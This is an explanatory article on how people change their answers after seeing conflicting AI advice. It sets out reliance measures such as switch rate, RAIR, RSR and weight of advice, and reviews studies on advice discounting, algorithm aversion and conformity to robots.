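# Changing one's answer after a conflicting AI answer: how often it helps and how often it harms

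## How a change of answer is recorded and scored

People who ask an AI for help often already have an answer. When the AI's answer differs, they can keep theirs or change it, and a change can correct a mistake or replace a right answer with a wrong one. Researchers have counted both kinds of change in many experiments, usually on short tasks with a known right answer, such as exam questions, medical scans and hotel reviews that may be fake. Some conclude that people cling to their own answers, and others that people give in too easily. Some find that the changes do more good than harm, while others doubt that people can tell a right AI answer from a wrong one at all. They disagree partly about how people behave and partly because the same set of answers yields very different percentages depending on the denominator.

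Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, gave questions from the US medical licensing exam to 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience. One question concerned a patient with a build-up of earwax who reported hearing well. A participant chose the correct answer, reasoning that the patient had no other complaint. The participant then read an analysis written by a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) that included the comment that the wax "may be contributing to undiagnosed hearing loss". The participant switched to a wrong answer and afterwards gave possible hidden hearing loss as the reason.

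### First answer, advice, final answer

The participant answered alone, saw the AI's advice, and then answered again. Psychologists who study how people take advice from one another use the same procedure and call it the judge-advisor system. The judge makes the decision and is responsible for it, while the advisor only gives an opinion. In the experiments on AI, the advisor is a program and the judge is usually a paid volunteer from an online platform.

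Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, ran the procedure with hotel reviews, half genuine and half fakes written by crowd workers. Each participant judged whether each of 16 reviews was fake or genuine and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. After each judgement, they saw the AI's verdict and could revise both their judgement and their confidence rating. The study paid participants a fixed fee plus 12 cents for each correct decision and gave them no feedback during the task.

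Experimenters can save time by skipping the first answer and showing the AI's answer together with the question, but then they can't tell whether people who agree with the AI would have given the same answer anyway. *Should I Follow AI-based Advice?* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. An AI answers 20 questions, 10 correctly and 10 wrongly. A person working alone also gets 10 right, including 8 that the AI got right. If this person then ignores the AI completely, their final answers still match 8 of its 10 correct answers, which looks like good judgement about when to listen. If the questions have two options, their answers also match 8 of the AI's 10 wrong answers, which looks like gullibility, even though the AI had no effect on them.

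In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) compared several medical studies in which doctors gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's diagnosis and then gave a final one. In one study, 12 radiologists looked for lesions in 120 knee MRI scans with a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In another, seven orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures in 12 X-rays with an AI that was right 78% of the time. Final answers matched the AI's about equally often, in 71% of the MRI decisions and 72% of the X-ray decisions, but the radiologists had switched to the AI's answer in only 3% of all decisions, against 19% for the orthopaedists. Campagner and colleagues also computed an influence index, which is the agreement with the AI after the advice minus the agreement before it, both corrected for chance. It was about zero for the MRI scans and 0.27 for the X-rays, though the X-ray study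 is so small that its exact figure deserves little weight. The radiologists could agree with the AI often while rarely switching because they were already right 79% of the time on their own. Two sources that are right 79% and 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions will agree on about two thirds of them even if their errors are unrelated.

Asking people for a first answer before showing them the AI's has drawbacks. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, give two reasons for preferring designs that show the question and the AI's answer together. Many real decisions involve no separate human answer before the AI comes in, and people who have committed themselves to an answer may anchor on it. These are fair reasons not to treat percentages from studies that ask for a first answer as a forecast of behaviour at work. But researchers can't observe a change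 of answer without a first answer.

### The eight combinations

On a question with two options, the first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. The last column of the table gives invented numbers for a person who answers 100 such questions. The first answer and the AI's answer are both right on 58 questions, only the AI's answer is right on 22, only the first answer is right on 12, and neither is right on 8.

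| First answer | AI's answer | Final answer | What happened | Invented count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | shared correct answer kept | 58 |
| right | right | wrong | shared correct answer dropped | 0 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | shared error kept | 8 |
| wrong | wrong | right | shared error dropped | 0 |
| wrong | right | right | switch that repairs an error | 11 |
| wrong | right | wrong | own error kept | 11 |
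| right | wrong | right | own correct answer kept | 9 |
| right | wrong | wrong | switch that spoils a correct answer | 3 |

The bottom four rows are the 34 conflict cases, and most of the measures use only these. Schemmer and colleagues leave out the agreement cases for two reasons. If all three answers are the same, nobody can observe whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. And if a person abandons an answer that the AI has just confirmed, it is doubtful that this counts as "reliance". Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, apply the same restriction by defining reliance as the probability that the decision-maker chooses the AI's recommendation given that it differs from the human one.

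Counting only disagreements leaves out the effect of agreement, which can make a person more confident. In the experiment with the medical exam questions, participants became more confident of their answer in 35.9% of all cases and less confident in 5.1%. Campagner and colleagues therefore also count some cases of agreement. They credit the AI when the person becomes more confident of a shared correct answer or less confident of a shared wrong one. Few other researchers do this, and a count of changed answers misses these changes in confidence.

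### The measures

*Adjust for Trust* (2025), a study of how people's trust affects their use of AI advice, defines the switch rate as the share of conflict cases in which the person switches to the AI's answer. In the invented example, the person switches in 11 + 3 = 14 of 34 conflicts, a rate of 41%. The rate measures how readily the person switches, but not whether the switches were wise.

For that one has to look at the direction of the change. A beneficial revision takes a person from a wrong first answer to a correct final one, and a harmful revision does the reverse. The example has 11 beneficial and 3 harmful revisions. These counts depend heavily on how often the chance arose, because nobody can make a harmful revision without having been right in the first place. Schemmer and colleagues deal with this by dividing each count by its own set of opportunities:

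RAIR = Σ CAIRᵢ / Σ CAᵢ

RSR = Σ CSRᵢ / Σ IAᵢ

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of wrong first answers that the person corrects when the AI's answer is correct. For each question i, CAᵢ is 1 if the first answer was wrong and the AI's answer was correct, and 0 otherwise. CAIRᵢ is 1 if CAᵢ is 1 and the final answer is correct, and 0 otherwise. RAIR is the sum of CAIRᵢ divided by the sum of CAᵢ, which is 11/22, or 50%, in the example.

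Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the opposite situation, where the first answer was correct and the AI's answer was wrong. IAᵢ is 1 in these cases, and CSRᵢ is 1 if the final answer is then still correct. In the example, the person keeps 9 of 12 correct answers, so RSR is 75%. One minus RSR is the uptake of wrong advice, here 25%.

Both rates run from 0 to 1, and a perfect judge would score 1 on each. Schemmer and colleagues doubt that anyone will, since some of an AI's errors follow no pattern that a person could learn to spot. Either rate is easy to push up alone. Someone who always switches has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and someone who never switches has the opposite. A person who tosses a coin in every conflict will score about one half on both. What separates a discerning person from a merely pliable one is the gap between the uptake of correct advice and the uptake of wrong advice,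 which is RAIR + RSR − 1. This gap is the person's discrimination. It is 50% − 25% = 25 percentage points in the example, and zero for the coin-tosser, the person who always switches and the person who never does. (Signal detection theory offers finer versions of the same idea.)

### From changes to accuracy

The link between changes and accuracy is a piece of bookkeeping:

final accuracy = first accuracy + beneficial revisions − harmful revisions

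with everything expressed as a share of all questions. The person in the example starts with 58 + 12 = 70 correct answers out of 100, gains 11, loses 3 and finishes with 78. The rule holds for any task with right and wrong answers, whatever the AI's answer was, because a final score can differ from a first score in no other way.

Written out with the two rates, the same sum shows where the gain comes from. The person repairs a share RAIR of the questions on which only the AI was right, and loses a share 1 − RSR of the questions on which only the person was right:

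78% = 70% + (22% × 0.50) − (12% × 0.25)

Two of these quantities describe the person's response to the AI. The other two, 22% and 12%, depend on how good the AI is and on how far its errors overlap with the person's. Accuracy can therefore rise even if the person has no idea when the AI is right. Suppose they switched in a random half of the conflicts. On average they would fix 11 errors and lose 6 correct answers, raising accuracy from 70% to 75%. About 65% of those blind switches would help, because the AI was right in 22 of the 34 conflicts. In general, the average gain from blind switching is the switch rate times the difference between the AI's accuracy and the person's. The person's actual switches helped in 11 of 14 cases, or 79%, which is good but only 14 percentage points above the rate for blind switching.

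A second benchmark is the AI working alone. The AI in the example is right on 58 + 22 = 80 questions, so the person would have done better by copying it every time. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate final accuracy from the AI's accuracy, so they don't need the person's first answer. They add the wrong AI answers that the person overrides and subtract the correct ones that the person overrides. Here that gives 80 + 9 − 11 = 78, the same total as before. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate, in terms of performance, only if the person with the AI does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. The person in the example made nearly four helpful switches for each harmful one and gained eight points, but doesn't meet this standard because 78 is below the AI's 80.

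### One set of answers, several percentages

The three harmful revisions in the example can appear in a report in quite different sizes.

| What the figure describes | Division | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful revisions among all questions | 3 / 100 | 3% |
| Correct first answers lost | 3 / 70 | 4% |
| Switches that harm | 3 / 14 | 21% |
| Uptake of wrong advice | 3 / 12 | 25% |

A supporter of the system could truthfully write that people lost only 4% of their correct answers and that nearly four in five switches helped. A critic could just as truthfully write that people gave up a correct answer in a quarter of the cases in which the AI wrongly contradicted it. The share of switches that help is useful for judging the changes people made, but it leaves out the changes they should have made and did not, which here are the 11 errors they kept. Uptake of wrong advice is a better guide to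 what happens when the AI fails. However, it doesn't measure how often the AI fails, and with a very accurate AI it may be based on only a handful of cases.

Published rates also depend on which trials are counted. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, harmful revisions made up 2.81% of all trials, averaged over the eight language models tested, but 10.3% of the trials in which the participant began with the right answer and the model had the wrong one. Both figures come from the same participants, but comparing the first with the rate at which people in another study followed wrong advice would make these clinicians seem unusually hard to mislead.

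An older measure of over-reliance gives a still higher figure. It takes all the questions the AI got wrong and counts how often the person's final answer was also wrong. In the example, the AI is wrong 20 times. The person ends up wrong on 11 of those, 3 after a harmful switch and 8 because they had made the same mistake before seeing any advice. Over-reliance is then 55%, more than double the uptake of wrong advice, even though the AI did not change the person's answer in those 8 cases. The older measure is useful for showing how often an AI's error goes uncorrected, but it greatly overstates how often the person yields to the AI.

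### More than two options, and numbers

Most of this, including the bookkeeping rule, also applies when a question has four or five options. But the person and the AI can then both be wrong and still disagree, so switching to the AI's answer can replace one wrong answer with another. When participants in the medical exam experiment read analyses by GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, they changed their answer in 37.8% of trials. Beneficial revisions made up 25.6% of trials and harmful ones 2.4%. In the remaining 10% or so, people moved from one wrong answer to another, and a report that lists only helpful and harmful changes would omit these trials.

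People can also move to an option that neither they nor the AI had chosen. Across all eight models, Cheng and colleagues counted 32 cases in which a participant reached the correct answer after reading an analysis that favoured a wrong one, and 19 in which a participant moved to a different wrong answer although the model's answer was correct. Presumably some of these participants took a fact from the analysis and drew their own conclusion. Because a person may abandon a correct answer for a third option, one minus RSR does not exactly equal the rate at which people adopt wrong advice. The 10.3% figure may include a few such moves.

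Estimates of quantities need a different measure, because a person can go part of the way. Researchers use the weight of advice, the fraction of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the person covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, give the example of a person who first estimates 150, receives the advice 163 and settles on 155. The person has moved 5 of the 13 units towards the advice, a weight of 5/13, or 0.38. A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, 0.5 that they moved halfway to it, and 1 that they adopted it. If the advice equals the first estimate, the formula divides by zero, so agreement cases drop out here too. Some researchers, including Campagner and colleagues, use absolute values in the formula, so a person who moved away from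 the advice, from 150 to 145, would also score 0.38.

Averages of this measure need care. Himmelstein and Budescu note that the weights typically pile up in three places: at 0, at 1, and somewhere between. An average of 0.3 could mean that everybody moved three tenths of the way, or that seven people in ten ignored the advice and the other three copied it. Those are different habits, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the other. The weight of advice also resembles the switch rate in what it leaves out. It records how far people moved, with no regard to whether the advice was any good. (On a two-option question every weight in a conflict case would be 0 or 1, and their average would simply be the switch rate.)

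### What the studies report

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) examined whether experiments use the same few measures, which would make them easier to compare. They searched two databases for studies published since 2018 and kept 22 of the 729 results. Each study had to include at least one behavioural measure of whether people relied on the AI appropriately, which excluded experiments that reported only accuracy, agreement or switching. The sample therefore makes the field's measurement practices look better than a random sample would.

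Even so, the reporting is incomplete. Of the 22 studies, 20 used a procedure with a first answer, at least in part, so nearly all the measures could have been calculated. Final accuracy appears in 16 studies, over-reliance in 13, RAIR in 10, RSR in 9 and under-reliance in 8. The switch rate appears in 8 according to the review's text and in 7 according to its table. Most studies report either over-reliance or RAIR, but not both; Raees and Papangelis list only two under both measures. Five studies report over-reliance without under-reliance, and one reports RAIR without RSR. Such one-sided figures are hard to use. If a new interface raises RAIR, it could mean that people have become better at recognising correct advice or just that they are switching more often, and only RSR can distinguish between the two.

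Papers differ in their terms as well as their measures. Raees and Papangelis describe three naming schemes for the eight combinations. A person who drops a wrong answer for the AI's correct one shows "appropriate reliance" in the oldest scheme, "correct AI reliance" in the one used with RAIR and RSR, and "beneficial over-reliance" in a scheme that treats AI advice as a form of dominance over the user. The term "over-reliance" therefore refers to a fault in most papers but occasionally to a success. A person who shares the AI's error and keeps it shows over-reliance in the oldest scheme, while the RAIR and RSR scheme omits this case.

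Campagner and colleagues use the term "switch fraction" for two different measures in one article. When they review earlier work, they divide the number of switches by the number of initial disagreements, but in their own set of measures they divide it by the total number of AI recommendations. The person in the invented example scores 41% by the first formula and 14% by the second.

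## The case that people keep their own answers too often

The oldest evidence that people change their answers too rarely comes from experiments in which the advisor was another person and the answer was a number. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) measured how much weight people gave an advisor's opinion in three studies, and how much they would pay for advice in a fourth. People gave the advice less weight than their own view. Yaniv and Kleinberger called this egocentric discounting, which means favouring one's own first view and giving advice less weight than its accuracy deserves. People also formed an opinion of an advisor quickly, and advisors lost a good reputation more easily than they gained one.

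*Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004), a follow-up study, shows the size of the effect. Thirty students estimated the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. They then saw each question again, with their own estimate and another student's, drawn at random by computer from a pool of 50. Each final estimate with a smaller error than average earned a one-shekel bonus. The mean shift was 27% of the way towards the advice, and 28 of the 30 students moved less than halfway on average. They had no good reason to favour their own first estimates, which were off by 56 years on average, while the advisors' were off by 50.

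Other experiments give similar figures. Himmelstein and Budescu report that people usually move an average of 20% to 30% of the way toward the advice. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 people. People moved 37% of the way when the description of the advisor gave no hint of quality, 32% when it suggested poor advice and 48% when it suggested good advice. So even when the advisor seemed to be an expert, people gave the advice slightly less weight than their own answers. The recipients' age, gender and culture made no difference.

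Morin, Jacquet and colleagues (2021), in *Social information use and social information waste*, reviewed 40 advice experiments and found that in every one, the mean weight people gave to advice was below one half in at least one condition. Because a single condition is enough to meet that criterion, the pooled averages are a better guide to the size of the effect. The review also covers different tasks, such as choosing repeatedly between two options with uncertain rewards. In those tasks, people learned well from their own results but made poor use of what others had chosen, which suggests that the problem is more specific than a general reluctance to change one's mind.

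### What moving halfway would gain

These weights are judged too low by comparison with the simple average of the two estimates. Suppose one person dates the opening of the Suez Canal to 1850 and another to 1880. The canal opened in 1869, so they are off by 19 and 11 years, but their average, 1865, is off by only 4, because errors on opposite sides of the truth partly cancel. If both people err on the same side, the average is off by the mean of their two errors, which is no worse than picking one of the estimates at random would be on average.

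The same point in general form shows how much a low weight costs. Assume that the two people are equally accurate, that neither tends to guess too high or too low, and that their errors are unrelated. If each estimate has error variance σ² and the person gives the advice weight w, the final estimate has

error variance = (1 − w)²σ² + w²σ²

Ignoring the advice (w = 0) leaves the variance at σ². Moving halfway toward the advice cuts the variance to 0.5σ² and the typical error (the square root of the variance) by 29%. Moving 27% of the way, the weight Yaniv observed, cuts the variance to 0.61σ² and the typical error by 22%, which is about three quarters of the available reduction.

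In Yaniv's study, most of the benefit came from seeing a second opinion at all, and the exact weight students gave it mattered little. Their mean error fell by a fifth, from 56 to 45 years. Yaniv used the correct dates to calculate the best weight to give the second opinion for each estimate. This averaged 0.44, which was 0.17 more than the students had given. Adding 0.17 to every weight would have lowered the final error of the better-informed half of the students from 38.9 to 37.8 years, and that of the other half from 50.7 to 48.1. The difference was not statistically significant.

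The calculation that makes discounting look almost harmless assumes that people move the same share of the way each time, and many do not. Soll and Larrick (2009) found that people tend either to choose between the two estimates or to average them. This accounts for the clusters of weights that Himmelstein and Budescu describe, with keepers at 0 and adopters at 1. It also accounts for the averagers at 0.5 that *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) reports in Soll and Larrick's data. The same person may be a keeper on one question and an adopter on the next. Yaniv's students show a similar spread, with 58% of their weights at 0.3 or lower, 20% around one half and 22% at 0.7 or higher.

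Someone can reach a mean weight of 0.27 on advice by keeping their own estimate on most questions and copying the advisor's on the rest. If the two sources are equally accurate and the person chooses between them blindly, this doesn't reduce the typical error at all. Choosing can beat averaging when one source is much more accurate and the person can usually identify it. Soll and Larrick modeled both strategies under different conditions and were surprised to find that averaging was more effective. The stronger criticism of people who keep their own answers is therefore that they discard a second opinion that would have cancelled some of their error. People who adopt the advisor's answer lose the same benefit by discarding their own.

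### Why people discount advice

Yaniv attributes discounting to the fact that people know the reasons for their own answer but not the advisor's, so their own answer seems better supported. If so, people who know more about a subject should discount advice more, because they can think of more reasons for their own answer. The better-informed half of the students did give the advice less weight, 0.20 compared with 0.33 for the other half. This result supports the explanation less than it appears to, because people who know more also have less to gain from advice and would be right to give it less weight even if they could see the advisor's reasons.

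Other experiments count against this explanation. Morin and colleagues report that people still favoured their first estimate when they could no longer see the evidence they had based it on. In other studies, experimenters showed people somebody else's estimate and falsely told them it was their own. People favoured that estimate too, although they could not have had private reasons for an answer they never gave. This finding also counts against the idea that the first number simply acts as an anchor, because then it should make no difference whose estimate people think it is.

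Soll and Mannes (2011), in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, tested whether people favour their own estimates because they think they are better than others or because they know the reasons behind their own estimates, and concluded that neither adequately explains the effect. Participants often ignored advice when revising their own estimates but averaged when combining two other people's estimates, although they had received identical feedback on how accurate everyone was. In the same research, participants estimated how many points basketball teams scored per game, with advisors who were more, equally or less accurate than they were. They gave better advisors more weight, but leaned towards their own estimates even with the most accurate advisors.

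Having their own answer seems to be part of the reason people keep it too often. *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions* describes three studies in which people used others' opinions to estimate the calories in foods. Those who did not form their own estimate first were less egocentric and more accurate. This somewhat supports Schoeffer and colleagues' concern about experiments in which people give a first answer.

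The distance between the two answers also matters, but researchers disagree about how. In a second experiment, Yaniv gave 48 students advice that was near their own estimate, at a medium distance or far away. The better-informed half gave near advice a weight of 0.33 and far advice 0.17, while the other half showed no clear trend. Three distances are too few to reveal a curve. *Using advice from multiple sources to revise and improve judgments* reports that people with several opinions available also discount those furthest from their own.

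*Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) reports six experiments on advice ranging from very near to far from people's own estimates. People gave less weight to far advice. They also gave less weight to very near advice, mostly because they saw no need to change, but it made them more confident in the estimate they kept. A mean weight of 0.3 therefore includes some zeros from people who took the advice as confirmation rather than ignored it. Although people gave far advice less weight, they still moved their estimates by more units as the distance grew. This looks more like slightly reduced sensitivity to larger differences than rejection of strange opinions.

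Another argument is that people do discount advice but are not foolish to do so. Jaquiery, in *Sensitivity of advice-taking to context*, simulated populations of 1,000 agents over 100 generations. Each agent made 60 estimates in its lifetime and combined each with another agent's advice, using an inherited weight, and the more accurate agents had more offspring. When advisors were honest and equally accurate, the best weight to give advice was one half. When advisors gave extreme and misleading advice in fewer than 1 in 100 cases, the population evolved to give advice a weight of only 0.2 to 0.3, the range found in most laboratory experiments. Most agents never met a misleading advisor, but the rare bad advice was so harmful that caution was still an advantage. Discounting also evolved when advice was about 30% noisier than the agents' own estimates, and even when everyone was honest and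 competent but expressed confidence on different scales.

The simulated agents could not tell whether advice was plausible, as people often can, so the exact frequencies mean little. But the argument does predict that people will discount advice less when they trust the advisor's motives. Jaquiery tested this in *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* with two advisors that produced advice in the same way. Participants read that one would give the best advice it could and that the other "might sometimes try to direct you away from the correct answer". Even when participants rated advice as honest, they gave it a weight of 0.67 if it came from the first advisor and 0.48 if it came from the second. The comparison rests on 15 people, and the analysis excluded anyone who hardly ever changed an estimate, which pushes both figures up and makes the gap between them more informative than their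 level.

Morin and colleagues are less convinced that suspicion is the cause. In most experiments, participants just see the other person's answer, and nobody tries to persuade them. In one kind of guessing game, people were more willing to follow a predecessor's explicit advice than to copy the predecessor's choice, the opposite of what we would expect if people were generally wary of persuasion. In their review, Morin and colleagues find no single cause that explains all the results. That seems fair, and it leaves open whether people discount a program's answers in the same way. A program's reasons may also be hidden, but people judge its motives and abilities differently.

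### Are machines discounted more than people?

For some years researchers disagreed about whether people trust algorithms less than they trust other people. Dietvorst and colleagues introduced the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015. As Love and colleagues describe the experiments, people could use either their own forecast or an algorithm's, and they lost more trust in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake than in a human who made the same mistake. In 2019, Logg and colleagues reported the opposite, which they called "algorithm appreciation". Their participants gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to the same kind of advice from people.

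Part of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024) reviews studies in which people were more averse to algorithms on subjective questions than on objective ones, and in which they relied on an algorithm more if they could adjust its answer slightly. The two early findings also concern different things, since a person may think highly of an algorithm at first and lose that confidence after seeing it make an error. Later studies comparing AI advice with advice from ordinary people have had mixed results. Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) found that people were more likely to act on the same advice if it was labeled as coming from AI, while Zheng and colleagues (2025) found no general preference in numerical estimates.

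In an experiment by Fu and Hanaki, 87 students at the University of Osaka read 30 Japanese news articles. Some were written by humans, some by GPT-2 (an early language model), and some began with human text that GPT-2 continued. For each article, the students estimated the percentage of human-written text, saw one piece of advice and estimated again. One group saw estimates from ChatGPT, running GPT-4, and the other saw fellow students' first estimates. The two kinds of advice were almost equally accurate, scoring 0.721 and 0.719 on a scale where a perfect estimate scores 1 and always guessing 50% averages 0.603.

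The students gave ChatGPT's advice a mean weight of 0.592 and their peers' advice 0.326. The weight on peers' advice reflects ordinary egocentric discounting. The weight on ChatGPT's advice is above one half, so on average these students ended up closer to ChatGPT's estimate than to their own. Their accuracy rose from 0.703 to 0.734, compared with a rise from 0.713 to 0.727 in the group with human advice. ChatGPT's advice received nearly twice the weight and came with about twice the gain in accuracy, but both gains were small.

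In 2025 Fu and Hanaki added three more groups. Students gave linguists' advice a weight of 0.551, ChatGPT's 0.505 and that of students from the earlier sessions 0.322. ChatGPT's weight was lower than in the first wave, which may reflect a change in people's views of AI, though the second wave also had different participants and an earlier questionnaire. The weight for peers hardly changed. In both waves, students heavily discounted advice from other students but not from ChatGPT.

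People can give a computer's advice fair consideration even when it doesn't come from a famous chatbot. Love and colleagues asked 89 people to estimate the proportions of blue and orange in a moving display, then gave them a computer's recommendation and let them revise. After each round, participants saw the true proportion, so they could learn how accurate the computer was. Most commonly, participants moved a roughly fixed share of the way toward the recommendation, however far it was from their own estimate, though some trusted distant recommendations less and others trusted them more.

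None of this suggests that people are especially stubborn about AI advice. It also weakens the generalization from human advisors to AI, because a mean weight of 0.3 for a fellow student's advice is a poor guide to the weight people will give a system they believe is good at the task.

### Quiz teams with two AI advisors

In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), people kept wrong answers at a higher rate than they gave up right ones. Twenty-three experienced quiz players competed in nine teams across two tournaments. On some questions, a team first agreed on an answer without help, then saw the answers of two AI systems, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer for points. The systems had cryptic nicknames, and their accuracy ranged from about 30% to 80%. Over 1,440 decisions, teams were right 42.8% of the time on their first answer and 81.7%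 on their final one.

Gor and colleagues report that teams with a wrong first answer missed available help in 3.9% of cases, and that teams with a right first answer let the AI mislead them in 1.7%. They conclude that the players' mistakes came mainly from too much caution. Missed help rose to 64.5% when one AI agreed with the team's wrong answer and the other had the right one, which they attribute to confirmation bias. The counts behind these percentages, calculated from the published rates and totals, give a different impression.

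| Situation | Wrong first answer kept despite available help | Right first answer given up |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 39 of 998 (3.9%) | 11 of 666 (1.7%) |
| An AI agreed with the first answer | 20 of 31 (64.5%) | 3 of 604 (0.5%) |
| No AI agreed with the first answer | 19 of 967 (2.0%) | 8 of 62 (12.9%) |

The bottom row comes closest to the conflict cases in other studies, because the team disagrees with all of its AI advisors. In that row the order reverses, with teams keeping a wrong answer in only 2.0% of cases and giving up a right one in 12.9%, although the second figure comes from just eight decisions.

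The overall rate of 1.7% is so low because most of the 666 cases gave the team little reason to abandon its correct answer. At least one AI supported that answer in 604 cases, and neither did in the other 62. The two AIs gave the same answer in 421 cases, so even if all 62 were among them, both AIs agreed with the team in at least 359, where it was unlikely to be misled.

The rate of missed help is also diluted, because 820 of its 998 cases involved teams that were unsure, many of which may have had no real answer to defend. Among teams that felt confident in a wrong answer, missed help rose to 16.9% of 178 cases, which is the best support in this study for the view that people hold on too much. But when no AI agreed with them, confident teams kept a wrong answer in 8.3% of cases and gave up a right one in 8.9%, so even they did not clearly favour their own view.

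The 64.5% concerns only 31 cases, but they account for about half of all the missed help. In those cases, one AI agreed with the team and the other did not. Keeping an answer that two of three sources share is a reasonable policy, but it always fails here because the category includes only cases in which the majority was wrong. Calling it bias would require knowing how often the same policy succeeded. The middle row of the table suggests that it often did, since teams whose first answer was right and supported by at least one AI kept that answer in 601 of 604 cases.

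The totals need some caution because the two denominators add up to 1,664, more than the 1,440 decisions, and 998 exceeds the roughly 820 wrong first answers that an initial accuracy of 42.8% implies. The comparison is also harder because the paper counts help as available if the right answer appears anywhere in either AI's output, including its explanation. The broad pattern probably holds, but a gap of two percentage points between rates with such different denominators is not good evidence that people keep their own answers too often.

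### When a low weight is a mistake

The main objection to the whole case is that holding on to an answer is an error only if the advice is better, or adds something, and the person has some way of knowing it. For numerical estimates, the best weight depends on the two error variances. If the errors are unrelated and neither source is biased, it is

best weight of advice = σ²ₚ / (σ²ₚ + σ²ₐ)

where σ²ₚ is the variance of the person's errors and σ²ₐ that of the advisor's. The best weight is one half for equally accurate sources. It falls to 0.27 when the advisor's typical error is about 1.6 times the person's. A person who discounts advice this heavily may have no fault beyond a mistaken guess about the advisor, and in most experiments they learn almost nothing about the advisor that could correct it.

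In Yaniv's third experiment, a computer generated poor advice by adding a fixed number of years to the student's own estimate or subtracting it, so that half of the advice pointed away from the truth. The 76 students gave the advice weights between about 0.2 and 0.4, and their mean error barely fell, from 65.6 years to 63.4. They gave somewhat more weight to the half that pointed towards the truth, so they had some ability to judge the advice's quality.

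Labels are an imperfect substitute for knowing how accurate a source is. In the second wave at Osaka, the students gave the most weight to the linguists, whose estimates scored 0.692 for accuracy, below both ChatGPT's 0.722 and the earlier students' 0.716. (The linguists, unlike the students, were not paid for accuracy.) It was sensible to trust experts on language, but giving the linguists even more weight would not have remedied discounting.

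The objection is stronger for questions with fixed options, because people cannot average their answer with the AI's so that errors can cancel. If the AI is only as accurate as the person, and the person cannot tell when it is right, switching to its answers does not improve accuracy on average, so keeping every first answer does no harm. Reluctance to switch lowers accuracy when the AI is clearly more accurate, as it was for the quiz teams, or when the person can tell when it is right. A pooled estimate that people adopt correct AI advice only 34% of the time is therefore not enough to conclude that they are too stubborn, since they might have followed wrong advice just as often.

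## The case that people give up correct answers too easily

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch found that people will sometimes give an answer they can see is wrong because everyone else in the room has given it. He showed a group a line and asked each member to say aloud which of three other lines had the same length. People who did this alone were right 99% of the time. In each group, only one person was a real participant. The other six to eight were actors, who all named the same wrong line in 12 of the 18 rounds. Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues (2018), in *Humans Conform to Robots*, report that participants gave the wrong answer 37% of the time in those rounds. According to *Trust Me on This One*, an article on voice assistants, 75% of participants did so at least once.

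Asch did not need to ask for a first answer, because nearly everyone would have given the right one. The 37% is therefore close to the rate at which people gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. Because the questions left almost no room for doubt, this is stronger evidence of yielding than most results with AI advice, where people who switch may have been unsure. Participants still gave the right answer in most rounds, even with the whole group against them.

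In 1955 Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two reasons for conforming. In informational conformity, a person treats other people's answers as evidence. In normative conformity, a person goes along with the group to gain acceptance or avoid standing apart, whatever they privately believe. Salomons and colleagues think Asch's participants mostly conformed for the normative reason. Informational conformity raises accuracy if the others know more, but normative conformity doesn't depend on whether the others are right. Normative conformity does seem to require others whose opinion matters to the person, though, and it isn't obvious that a machine's would.

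### Groups of robots and bots

When researchers replaced Asch's actors with robots, adults mostly stopped conforming. Salomons and colleagues describe two such attempts. Brandstetter, Beckner and colleagues used four small humanoid robots and tested people on verb tenses as well as lines. Their participants conformed to human actors but not to the robots. Shiomi and Hagita tried robots that looked at one another before answering, and they found no significant effect either. Vollmer and colleagues, in *Children conform, adults resist* (2018), also found that adults yielded to other adults on the line task but not to robots. Children aged 7 to 9 did yield to the robots. (The robots stood about 60 centimetres tall, according to Bielefeld University, so the adults' resistance may not extend to every machine.)

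Discover's *Children Give in to Robot Peer Pressure* reports that 74% of the children's wrong answers matched the robots'. This is not the share of children who conformed, and random mistakes would match the robots' answers half the time because there were only two wrong lines to choose from. In *Adults still can't resist*, Qin, Chen and colleagues (2022) object that a person is unlikely to face a group of robots alone. They studied groups in which people outnumbered robots and concluded that a robot can induce normative conformity in adults after all.

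Comparing lines is a poor test of informational conformity because nobody needs help with it, so Salomons and colleagues used a card game with no obvious right answer. Participants picked which of six drawings best fitted a word such as "irony", saw how many players had picked each card, and could then change their choice. In six of the 20 rounds, all three robots picked a plausible card that differed from the participant's. The 15 participants who saw the robots' choices switched in 29% of these rounds. Another 15, who did not see them, switched in 6%. When the word was "control", every participant picked a drawing of a hand holding a tornado and nobody switched, which suggests that people yielded only when they were unsure.

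Most participants said they had switched because they trusted the majority or thought the robots were better at the game. None gave peer pressure as the reason, although those who reported feeling more pressure switched more. After a switch that turned out right, participants switched in the next such round 55% of the time, compared with 29% after a switch that turned out wrong. These percentages are rough because there were only 15 participants. The switches were not mistakes on average, since the robots were right in three of the six rounds.

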